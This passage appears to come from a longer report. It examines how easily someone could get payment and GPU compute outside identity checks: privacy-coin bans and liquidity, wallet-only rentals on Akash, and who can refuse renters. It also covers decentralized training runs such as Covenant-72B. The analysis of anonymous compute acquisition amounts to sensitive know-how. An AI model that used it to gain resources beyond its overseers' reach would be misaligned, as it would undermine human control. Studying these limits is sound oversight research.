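The ban applies to companies that hold or move coins for customers. It doesn't forbid people from owning Monero or paying each other with it, and the regulation's preamble exempts wallet software providers that don't control users' coins.

Japanese exchanges dropped privacy coins in 2018 under pressure from their regulator, and South Korea barred its exchanges from handling them in 2021. Oramas (2026), in *Monero Usage Holds Firm Despite Exchange Delistings, TRM Labs Finds*, mentions a ban in Dubai. CoinGape reports that the Philippines prohibited local providers from supporting such coins in June 2026. The United States has no such ban and lets brokers sell the Zcash fund.

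### The case for financial privacy

A bank and, with legal authority, the police can see a customer's account, but neighbors, employers and competitors can't. Public blockchains have no such barrier. An employer who pays wages in USDC lets every employee look up the company's balance, and a shop can see how much money a customer has left. Visible balances also put wealthy holders at risk of robbery or kidnapping. Two of the plaintiffs in the Tornado Cash case had lawful reasons of this kind for wanting privacy.

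Privacy also protects people who receive money without knowing its history. A seller who accepts stolen stablecoins may have their own address frozen. Monero coins have no visible history, so each one is worth as much as any other.

The European regulation that imposes the 2027 ban on privacy coins is more lenient toward cash. It permits cash payments to businesses of up to €10,000, even though banknotes carry no record of who has held them. A comparable rule for privacy coins would let exchanges sell them to identified customers up to some limit. Supporters of the ban can reply that cash is bulky and has to change hands in person, while someone can send millions in Monero across the world within minutes. Ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment from abroad, ask for Monero for that reason.

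Banning privacy coins from exchanges also affects users unequally. People who were willing to identify themselves are the most likely to comply, while those with something to hide have the strongest reason to look for another route. The remaining routes are slower and more expensive, however, so a ban raises costs for criminals too. Knowing how much of Monero's use is criminal would help in judging such a ban, but the coin's design prevents anyone from measuring it. Renwick and Gleasure consider delisting effective but acknowledge a growing tension with the public's interest in privacy.

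### How long a large sale would take

To sell a large amount without pushing the price down, a trader spreads the sale over time and keeps to a small part of each day's trading. If *S* is the value of the sale, *V* the market's daily volume and *f* the fraction of that volume the seller takes, then

days needed = *S* / (*f* × *V*)

A second AktienCheck article, also titled *Monero Kurs* (2026), gives a volume of $158 million across all exchanges on November 26. A seller limited to 5 percent of that volume could sell $7.9 million a day. The table also shows what happens if KuCoin's 47 percent disappears and none of it moves to another exchange.

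| | Daily volume | Sold per day at 5% | Days to sell $10 million | Days to sell $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges, November 26 | $158 million | $7.9 million | 1.3 | 127 |
| Without KuCoin | $84 million | $4.2 million | 2.4 | 239 |

These times are probably too short, because trading was unusually heavy after the KuCoin announcement and some reported volume on any exchange may be wash trading. A seller could sell faster by taking 20 percent of the volume, which would cut 127 days to 32 but push the price down. Selling slowly is also risky, since Monero lost about a quarter of its value in the month to November 26.

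The same arithmetic applies to buying. A billion dollars is about an eighth of the value of all Monero, and converting the $6.3 billion from the Binance theft would take more than two years at 5 percent of the November 26 volume. ForkLog's *Mass Delistings Bolster Monero's Monopoly in the Darknet* links interest in Monero to a theft of more than $200 million in January 2026, the month of the record price. Even that sum would take 25 days to convert at the same rate, so buying faster would have driven the price up.

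Zcash has at times had a deeper market. On busy days in November 2025, more than $1 billion of it was traded, and a seller limited to 5% of that volume would need 20 days to sell $1 billion. But volume that depends on a rally can disappear when the rally ends, and anyone who needs the shielded pool must still trade through an exchange that may accept only transparent coins.

None of this limits someone who wants to rent a server for $500 a month, because that payment is about three millionths of Monero's volume on a single day.

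### Few sellers accept the coins

The harder problem for a small holder is finding sellers who accept the coins. A few hosting companies and VPN providers take Monero, but large clouds, landlords and most shops don't. Holders usually have to exchange their coins for something else first, which makes them rely again on the companies they had avoided. A service that converts coins to cash may refuse those whose origin it can't check, and a stablecoin's issuer can blacklist the holder's address.

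Decentralized exchanges help less with Monero than with other coins. Monero has its own blockchain, so a Uniswap pool can hold only a wrapped version, a token on another network that is meant to represent Monero and whose value depends on whoever issues or backs it. CoinGape reports that one such token, XMR1, suffered a suspected security breach on November 20, 2026, although Monero's own network was unaffected. Two people can also swap bitcoin for Monero directly, using cryptography that stops either from keeping both coins, but each must first find a partner with the right amount.

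TRM says that gangs often request ransoms in Monero and may offer a discount to victims who pay with it, yet most ransoms still arrive in bitcoin. Victims have to buy the coin before paying, and bitcoin is much easier to buy.

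## Akash, io.net and Vast.ai: renting GPUs from independent owners

Akash, io.net and Vast.ai rent out GPUs that belong to many separate owners, from data centers with spare servers to people with a gaming computer at home. Akash uses a blockchain to record offers and hold the renter's money. Vast.ai is an ordinary company with a website and terms of service. The company behind io.net also runs a website where customers have accounts, but it uses a blockchain for payments.

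### How a rental works on Akash

The American company Overclock Labs developed Akash, which opened in 2020 as a market for spare server capacity and added GPUs in 2023. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a renter first writes a file that lists the programs to run, the processors, memory and GPUs those programs need, and the highest price the renter will pay. The renter then posts this on the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5, which opens an order for about five minutes.

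Suppliers, whom Akash calls providers, run software that watches for orders and bids automatically. Most bids arrive within two minutes, and none may exceed the renter's maximum price. When the renter accepts a bid, this creates a lease that fixes the price and reserves the machine. The renter sends instructions directly to the provider, without putting them on the blockchain, and the renter's programs usually start within a minute.

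The deposit sits in escrow, an account controlled by the blockchain's software, so neither side can simply take it. The blockchain adds a block about every six seconds, or 600 an hour, and each block pays the provider a small amount:

payment per block = hourly price / 600

A GPU rented at $2.35 an hour costs about 0.39 cents per block, or $394.80 a week. If the renter deposits $400 in escrow and closes the lease after three days, the provider keeps $169.20 and the renter gets back $230.80. The renter's programs stop when the escrow is empty. The provider can also end the lease early, and the renter then gets back the unspent money.

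Payments go out every six seconds, so the provider extends almost no credit and the renter never pays far ahead. But the software can't verify that the machine did its job, so payments continue until someone closes the lease. Providers also put down a deposit with each bid, to discourage anyone from flooding the market with bids, and get it back when the bid closes.

The escrow holds ACT, a credit worth about a dollar that users can't transfer to one another. Until March 23, 2026, renters could pay in a version of USDC brought over from another blockchain, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Now the renter's payment buys Akash's token, AKT, on the open market. The software destroys the AKT and issues ACT in its place, and the provider later converts the ACT it earns back into AKT.

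The change was meant to make demand for computing raise demand for AKT. It also means escrow no longer depends on a token backed by USDC, which Circle can freeze. But Akash's community can still change the rules. AKT holders approved the new system with 99.7 percent of the vote. A safety mechanism can also pause the creation of ACT, and renters may top up their escrow in AKT during a pause.

### Who can turn a renter away

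No company approves orders on Akash, but each provider decides whether to bid. Akash had an average of 58 active providers in the first quarter of 2026. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of refusing a particular renter, the chance that all 58 would refuse would be about 0.2 percent. If only five had the right kind of GPU, the chance that all five would refuse would be 59 percent. In practice, the bidding software receives a blockchain address and a list of requirements, so a provider has little reason to refuse unless someone has flagged the address.

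The provider has more power once a program is running on its machine. It can close the lease and may be able to inspect what the renter is doing. Some machines have hardware that encrypts a program's memory so the operator can't read it, but a renter has to look for a provider that offers this.

Most of Akash's customers use Console, a website where the blockchain is hardly visible. Akash Network's *Console Split*, a 2026 proposal, states that credit card users account for more than 85 percent of spending on Console. They sign in with an email address or an account at another service, and Console holds a wallet for them. A free trial also requires a card. These customers depend on a bank, a card network and Console's operator, much like the customers of a large cloud.

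The proposal called for moving the other customers to a separate program, Console Air, which accepts only a wallet. Its users sign their own transactions and pay into escrow directly, with no email address or card. Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air* explains that anyone can run a copy of the program on their own computer. The main site was due to remove its wallet features on May 18, 2026, but existing rentals would continue because the leases are on the blockchain.

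Customers cannot rent from Vast.ai with only a wallet. They need an account, which the company can close however they pay. In *Vast.ai*, an old discussion on the fast.ai forum, the company says it is a Delaware corporation with an American bank account and uses Stripe to process credit cards. It has since also accepted cryptocurrency through payment processors, which customers use to add money to their accounts. Its terms of service, which include its *Data Processing Agreement*, bind each customer.

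Customers of io.net also open an account. They can pay with USDC or the company's own token, IO, both on the Solana blockchain, and the company has added card payments. Paying from a private wallet removes the bank from the transaction, but io.net still decides who may use its service.

| | Akash, through Console | Akash, through a wallet | Vast.ai | io.net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the renter needs | Email or another login, and a card | A wallet | An account | An account |
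| Payment | Credit card | AKT, converted to ACT | Card, or cryptocurrency through a processor | USDC, IO or card |
| Who matches renter and supplier | The blockchain | The blockchain | The company | The company |
| Who can refuse the renter | Bank, card network, Console, each provider | Each provider | Payment company, Vast.ai, each host | io.net, and the card network or Circle |

Someone using a wallet still has to obtain AKT, perhaps from a centralized exchange that has identified them. The lease also publicly records the renter's address, the provider, the type of machine and the price. A cloud company keeps comparable records private, but it knows the customer's name.

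### Checking that the chips exist

These markets check suppliers more closely than they check renters, because a renter can't see the machine. Someone who offers an expensive GPU may have a cheap one or none, and rewards for suppliers give them more reason to lie.

In early 2024, as io.net prepared to launch its token, it promised some of the tokens to people who connected GPUs. Suppliers could earn rewards for hardware that no customer had rented, so they could profit by listing chips that did not exist. The company introduced a test to detect fakes, and on April 25 it noticed a surge of changes to the database that described its GPUs. According to io.net, attackers had used a software flaw to alter the records without gaining access to the GPUs.

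The company then required suppliers to restart and update their software, and the number of connected GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. Some of the missing GPUs were real ones whose owners had not yet updated, so not all of the drop was due to fraud. The original count was still a poor measure of how many GPUs customers could rent. After the attack, io.net ran regular computing challenges to test whether each GPU could do the work expected of its model.

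Akash has relied on people it calls auditors to vet providers. According to Akash Network, a provider that wants the audited badge must have its listing and equipment reviewed, run a benchmark program for a long period, and be reachable on Discord. Renters can choose to accept bids only from audited providers, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. In *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, Akash Network acknowledges that manual checks are hard to scale and proposes having the hardware identify itself with a cryptographic signature.

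A newer proposal from Akash Network would replace the badge with five levels:

| Level | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|
| 4 | Registration on the blockchain and a working connection; everything else is its own claim |
| 3 | Officially signed software, a known operator and a contact address |
| 2 | Tests that confirm the hardware and its location, 30 days of availability, and a deposit it can lose for lying |
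| 1 | 90 days with at least 99 percent availability, and regular performance tests |
| 0 | An outside inspection of the building and a registered business |

Under this scheme, auditors would post their own deposits. If two of them disagreed about a provider by more than one level, the blockchain would cancel their conflicting assessments and freeze their deposits. The proposal treats performance tests as the final safeguard, because a provider that claims eight powerful GPUs must match their speed.

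Vast.ai's page for prospective suppliers, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, tells them to verify their identity with the company and sign a hosting agreement before they install its software. Users of Homenode, Akash's new program for home GPU owners, must also enter a contract with a company by accepting Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026).

These checks protect renters from suppliers, and none identifies the renter. They still affect how far a government could control the market, because renters with valuable work will prefer suppliers with a known operator and a confirmed location, which are the easiest for police or regulators to find. A provider at Akash's proposed Level 4 could remain anonymous, but it would have trouble attracting customers who need reliability.

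### How many GPUs these markets have

Akash publishes far more about its activity than the other two, but the figures conflict. Javed's *2025 Year in Review*, written for Akash, gives more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilization of 60 percent. TokenPost reports that Messari, a cryptocurrency research company, counted an average of 334 available GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, of which renters used 84.

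TokenPost reports 33.7 percent utilization, but 84 of 334 is 25 percent. Its percentage changes imply that renters used about 197 of 786 GPUs in the last quarter of 2025, also 25 percent. The 33.7 percent could be an average of daily rates, which need not match the ratio of two averages. Javed's 1,000 might be a peak or a running total instead of the number available at one time. Neither figure supports the idea that Akash had 600 busy GPUs at the start of 2026. A later daily count on the news site Index.vn showed 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs, fewer than in the first quarter.

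Other measures of activity need the same caution. Javed reports that users created 3.1 million deployments on Akash in 2025, 466 percent more than in 2024, and attributes this to AI agents that rent machines for short tasks. But new leases rose only 2.2 percent, to about 126,000. A deployment becomes a rental only when the user accepts a provider's bid, so even if each rental needed just one lease, at most about 4 percent of deployments became rentals. A spam attack on Akash in March 2025 may account for many of the rest.

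Revenue is harder to inflate, though a provider could still rent from itself. Renters spent about $3.15 million on Akash in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, lease revenue fell 45 percent from the previous quarter to $253,250, even though new leases rose 27 percent to 43,540. Revenue per new lease therefore fell from about $13.40 to $5.80. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) highlights a record $5 million in computing spending, but that total covers Akash's whole history.

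At $2.35 an hour, one H100 costs $5,076 for a 90-day quarter. Total spending on Akash in the first quarter would have covered about 50 H100s, though some of it went to machines without GPUs. Wallet users accounted for at most 15 percent of spending on Console. If they accounted for 15 percent of all spending on Akash, they paid about $38,000, enough for seven or eight H100s. Their share could be higher, since some wallet users rent through other software.

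AkashML, a service that runs open-weight models on Akash's GPUs and sells the output, handled 1.7 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) a day in early 2026 through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Javed. That is about 20,000 tokens a second, or roughly 230 for each of the 84 GPUs in use if AkashML had occupied all of them. This is a modest load for modern chips, so a small market can produce a substantial amount of AI output.

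Vast.ai is said to have 17,000 GPUs. On its page for suppliers, the company advertises more than 120,000 customers and "hundreds of hosts" but doesn't give a GPU count. If 500 hosts owned 17,000 GPUs, each would have 34 on average, or about four large servers, so the figure is plausible. Outsiders can browse the machines on offer, but only the company has the rental records, so nobody else can confirm how many are in use.

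After 2024, io.net still had far fewer usable GPUs than it advertised. The company advertised more than 300,000 "verified" GPUs, while its own dashboard listed only several thousand as ready to join a customer's cluster.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that the largest single site had about 300,000. The table compares the markets with that stock by counting every GPU they offered as an H100, which overstates their share because many are consumer cards with less memory and speed.

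| | GPUs | Basis of the figure | Share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, in use, early 2026 | 84 | Messari, through TokenPost | 0.0005% |
| Akash, available, early 2026 | 334 | Messari, through TokenPost | 0.002% |
| io.net, after the 2024 update | about 10,000 | The company | 0.06% |
| Vast.ai | 17,000 | Unconfirmed claim | 0.1% |
| Largest single site, late 2025 | 300,000 | Epoch AI | 1.9% |

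The largest site had about 900 times as many H100-equivalents as Akash had GPUs. Using the table's figures for io.net and Vast.ai, the three markets together would have less than a tenth of that site's capacity. The world stock has grown since late 2025, so the markets' shares of it are probably smaller now unless they have grown as quickly.

### The shortage of rental GPUs in 2026

Peer-to-peer GPU markets began with the idea that many GPUs sit idle and their owners would rent them out at a low price. In 2026 there were few idle GPUs. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry and helps buyers find GPUs, bases its price index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

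Price increases understate the shortage, because many providers had nothing to sell at any price. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long contract, had sold out for every type of GPU. When it looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers competed to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, a newer chip, on terms that let Amazon take the machine back. Customers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September.

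Demand and supply both contributed. AI companies needed more chips as people began to use AI agents, which run many steps for each task, and as image and video generation grew. At the same time, a steep rise in memory chip prices made servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or canceled purchases. AI companies also renewed their contracts for older H100s, so those chips never returned to the market.

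The shortage had not ended by the summer. On August 11, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, announced that its revenue had more than doubled and its order backlog had reached $104 billion (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

A GPU shortage can either add supply to peer-to-peer markets or take it away. Higher prices could attract owners who had not bothered to rent out their GPUs. Akash opened Homenode to such owners in February 2026, accepting high-end consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. But owners of data-center chips can now get one-year contracts, which could draw those chips away from peer-to-peer markets. A GPU rented a quarter of the time at $2.35 an hour earns an average of $0.59 an hour. To match a contract that pays $2.35 around the clock, its owner would have to charge $9.40 an hour.

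Akash's figures fit the second effect. Its GPU capacity fell by more than half in the quarter when rental GPUs became almost impossible to find elsewhere. The capacity that left had been idle about three-quarters of the time, so its owners would have gained from any steady contract. But TokenPost's account of the Messari report gives no cause, and the loss of one or two large providers could explain the drop of 450 GPUs.

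Three-quarters of the remaining GPUs stood idle during a shortage, which is harder to explain. They may have been the wrong kind, too expensive, or too scattered to use together. Customers may also not trust an unfamiliar provider with an important job or private data. Whatever the reason, an idle GPU on Akash doesn't seem to be a close substitute for an H100 at a large provider.

### Why linked clusters are rare

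A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so several have to share it and exchange data constantly. In a data center, eight H100s in one server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second, and a special network links the servers. A sample provider in Akash's documentation has a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second.

To build a cluster, an owner has to buy identical machines, put them in one building and pay for the network. The owner can then rent the whole cluster to an AI company. SemiAnalysis reports that most GPU rentals by value are under contracts of at least several months, and that the four- and five-year deals often cover tens of thousands of GPUs. Such contracts also help the owner borrow money to build the next cluster. Renting the same GPUs to strangers by the hour would bring less certain income, so large clusters rarely reach peer-to-peer markets except between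 contracts.

The markets' design also favors single machines. On Akash, each group of programs runs with one provider. A renter can place several groups with different providers, but each group then has its own lease and the machines must communicate over the internet.

Distance matters less for running a model than for training one. Suppose a renter splits a model's layers across three servers in different cities, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each pair. To produce one token, data must travel from the first server to the second, then to the third and back to the first, which takes 150 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets fewer than seven tokens a second, even if the GPUs take no time. That is slow but usable for some purposes, and the servers can handle many users at once. Training requires the machines to exchange far more data, and projects such as INTELLECT-1 have developed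 special methods for training between distant machines.

### What it would cost to run a very large model

The memory that a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, which loses some precision but often works well, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 GPUs.

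Renting 18 GPUs at $2.35 an hour each costs $30,456 for a 30-day month (18 × $2.35 × 720 hours). On Akash, a bid for all 18 at that price would be about 0.07 ACT per block. The table gives the same calculation for two smaller models, one the size of DeepSeek-R1. The last two columns are calculated as if all of Akash's GPUs were H100s that a renter could combine freely.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | H100s for the weights | Monthly rent | Copies on Akash's 334 GPUs | Copies on its 250 idle GPUs |
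|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | $1,692 | 334 | 250 |
| 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 | $8,460 | 66 | 50 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $30,456 | 18 | 13 |

In practice, a renter would need at least three servers, or 24 GPUs, to run one copy of the largest model, because the model also needs memory for the conversations it is processing and data-center servers usually contain eight GPUs. That raises the monthly rent to $40,608 and reduces the number of copies the idle GPUs could run to ten. If many of Akash's GPUs are consumer cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, a copy running on those cards would need at least 59 of them.

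The price is also optimistic, because $2.35 was the rate for a one-year contract in March 2026, and a renter who wants a month can expect to pay more. Eight B200s have just over 1.4 terabytes of memory combined, barely enough for the weights. At the $14 per GPU-hour that some customers offered Amazon, they would cost $80,640 a month.

One copy on 18 GPUs would cost about $91,000 a quarter, more than a third of all renter spending on Akash in the first quarter of 2026. The 70-billion-parameter model would fit on a single H100 or on two of the consumer cards that Homenode accepts, and a renter would need only one willing provider.

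## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training models over the internet

A few GPUs rented from strangers are enough to run an open-weight model, but training a new one takes far more machines, which have to exchange data throughout the run. In late 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on GPUs on three continents that communicated over the internet. By March 2026 Covenant AI had trained Covenant-72B, which is seven times larger, and had accepted machines from people it had never approved. The leading AI companies still use about a thousand times as much computing to train one model.

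### Why training needs fast links

In training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and the computer calculates a gradient, a list with one small correction for every parameter. Machines usually share this work through data parallelism, where each machine holds a full copy of the model and reads different text. After every step, the machines average their gradients to keep the copies identical, and they can't start the next step until the averaging is done.

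The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this means for a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, sent once in each direction,

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × 32 / connection speed

In ten minutes the home connection moves 36 billion bits, enough for about 560 million parameters, which Epoch rounds to 600 million. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so exchanging them all once would take about eight days. Its training needed some 235,000 such exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. Links between servers in a data center carry tens of gigabytes a second, thousands of times more than the home connection.

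### Exchanging less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each machine train its own copy of the model for many steps before the machines combine their changes. Its developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. If the machines synchronize after every step, the GPUs work for 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25 percent of the time. Synchronizing every 500 steps raises this to 2,000 of every 2,060 seconds, or 97 percent.

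The copies diverge in the meantime, which harms training more as the number of copies grows. Epoch cites tests by Zachary Charles and colleagues in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has an equal effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times the computing of a data center to produce an equally good model. Kryś and colleagues cite the same tests for a more hopeful result, that DiLoCo works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary training. The sixfold figure is an extrapolation, since neither INTELLECT-1 nor Covenant-72B ever combined the work of more than 20 participants at once.

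Machines can also send less in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. A change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, or about 146 times less. Each machine saves what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes.

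Other methods send one part of the model while the GPUs continue to train, which avoids much of the delay. INTELLECT-1 only left 100 steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Epoch estimates that stronger compression would have allowed a model eight times larger over the same connections, and that continuing to train during the exchanges would have doubled the size again. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so computing grows with the square of model size, and a model 16 times larger would take 256 times as much. Epoch expects that bandwidth will not be the limit any time soon, though it concedes that some of the methods will fail at scale or in combination.

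### Splitting the model between machines

With data parallelism, every participant needs hardware that can hold the whole model. The startup Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine sends its intermediate results to the machine that holds the next layers, which sends corrections back.

The intermediate results are large too. In Pluralis-8B, which the company trained in 2026, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at each handover, or 671 million bits. Sending them over a connection of 200 megabits a second takes more than three seconds. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) restricts the layers so that a hundredth as many numbers carry the same results. In the live run, contributors' machines typically waited 139 milliseconds for data and computed for 276.

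This approach suits large models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent at each handover but quadruples the computing between handovers, so connection speed matters less. Toth and Oprisa go further and train each group of layers on its own objective, though so far only in small prototypes.

### Reinforcement learning needs less contact

After a model has learned from text, developers often improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Kryś and colleagues note that a model may process text 1,000 times for each time it computes corrections.

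Machines that only generate attempts send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with gradients. They need enough memory to run the model but not to train it, and they can use a version that is two to five updates old. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's 2025 run, generating answers took four times as much computing as training on them, and more than 800 machines contributed. Anyone could join, so Prime Intellect developed a method for verifying that an answer came from the right model and not from a substitute that takes less computing to run.

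INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so only the last stage of its training, reinforcement learning, ran over the internet. The gain from that stage is doubtful. Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the cause could be flaws in reinforcement learning generally rather than the use of scattered machines.

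### What the runs produced

For training from scratch, a common rule of thumb gives the computing as

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text

INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The table uses the same rule for every other model except Pluralis-8B, for which Avraham and colleagues report a measured total. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who used the same method to test every model that has a score in the table.

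| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could contribute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Machines the company's server admitted | Not tested |
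| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Meta only | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta only | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 ran on at most 14 participants' machines at a time, each with eight H100s donated by sponsors. Because Prime Intellect chose the participants, it could mostly trust their work. The machines trained for about 38 minutes, then spent 8.3 minutes synchronizing. Epoch estimates that the model performs about as well as a small Alibaba model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computing, and concludes that the method reduced quality only a little. INTELLECT-1 compares less favorably with Llama 2 7B, although Meta used 40 percent more computing.

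Consilience 40B comes from Nous Research, another American startup, which runs a network called Psyche for such projects. Contributors again needed approval. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU, and it trailed the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests. That version came from the first stage of a continuing run, so a later one may be better.

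### Covenant-72B: open to anyone with a server

Covenant AI did not approve participants in advance, so it had to judge the work they submitted. In every round, a computer called a validator ran quick checks on all participants, such as whether their copy of the model matched the shared one. For some participants, it also measured how much their submission improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text, and whether it helped more on text assigned to them than on other text. Someone who had copied another participant's work would show no advantage on their own assignment and would lose points. The system scaled down unusually large submissions so that nobody could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator used the work of 16.9 of them. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

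Contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. Taking part was expensive because each participant needed eight B200 GPUs. At the $14 an hour per GPU that some customers offered Amazon during the 2026 shortage, eight would cost $2,688 a day.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, over connections of no more than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. One compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second, but 75 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, so Lidin and colleagues may have confused the two units. If so, participants had connections eight times as fast as reported,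 which few homes have.

The finished Covenant-72B is much better than earlier decentralized models. It slightly beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU with just over half as much training text, but scored 80.6 percent to Llama's 84.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B roughly matched a model that anyone could download almost three years earlier.

The run also depended on a few organizations. All updates passed through storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the validator decided whose work counted. After the model came out, Covenant AI left Bittensor. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theater" and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects and selling tokens to pressure the company. BTC-ECHO found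 no independent confirmation. TAO fell about 18 percent. If the accusations are true, one person could cut off funding for a project that anyone could join.

The startup 0G Labs disputes Covenant's record. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says that in July 2025 it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over ordinary 1-gigabit connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and that it has begun to retrain the model in public. Training over slow links doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders could take part.

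### Pluralis-8B: smaller machines and a gatekeeper

In 2025, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. Pluralis-8B, which ran from May 14 to June 23, 2026, was open to much smaller machines than Covenant-72B. A contributor needed one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. In total, 330 machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time.

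A server called the Authorizer had to approve each machine before it could join the run, although Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless. The server checked the hardware, the connection and whether the contributor was running unmodified software, then assigned each machine its layers. Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its short-lived credential. The system also dropped machines that failed to complete two out of three consecutive averaging rounds.

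The company also supplied much of the computing. It ran the first and last groups of layers entirely on its own machines, which provided 30 percent of the total, and kept four more machines in each of the five groups between them. Most contributors don't seem to have been gamers at home, since half of their machines had more than about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is typical of servers.

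Pluralis plans for contributors to share in the value of the finished model. Since each machine holds only some layers, no contributor can take the model and use it alone. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends this idea to a design in which no participant can ever recover the full set of parameters. In the 2026 run, however, Pluralis could assemble the model itself because it had machines at every stage and regularly saved copies. Contributors could see their score and ranking on a public website.

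The model's prediction error ended close to that of a reference run in one data center, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The comparison shows that these changes did little harm, but it can't show how much the compression affected the error, because the reference run used the same compression. The reference run also stopped before the halfway point. For each unit of computing power, the distributed run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same speed.

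### Epoch AI's forecast

At the end of 2025 Epoch AI compared the largest decentralized runs with the frontier. They had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch puts at about 20 times a year, while the frontier was growing about 5 times a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and the time to close it would be

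log(1,000) / log(20 / 5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which would mean 2031, but the result is sensitive to the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years is 14-fold a year, and at that rate catching up would take about six and a half years. At 10-fold a year, it would take ten years.

Epoch doubts that the trend can last that long, because decentralized projects would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. To gauge what is possible, it looks at Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is a different kind of work, so the figure is only a rough guide to magnitude. Bitcoin's mining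 equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

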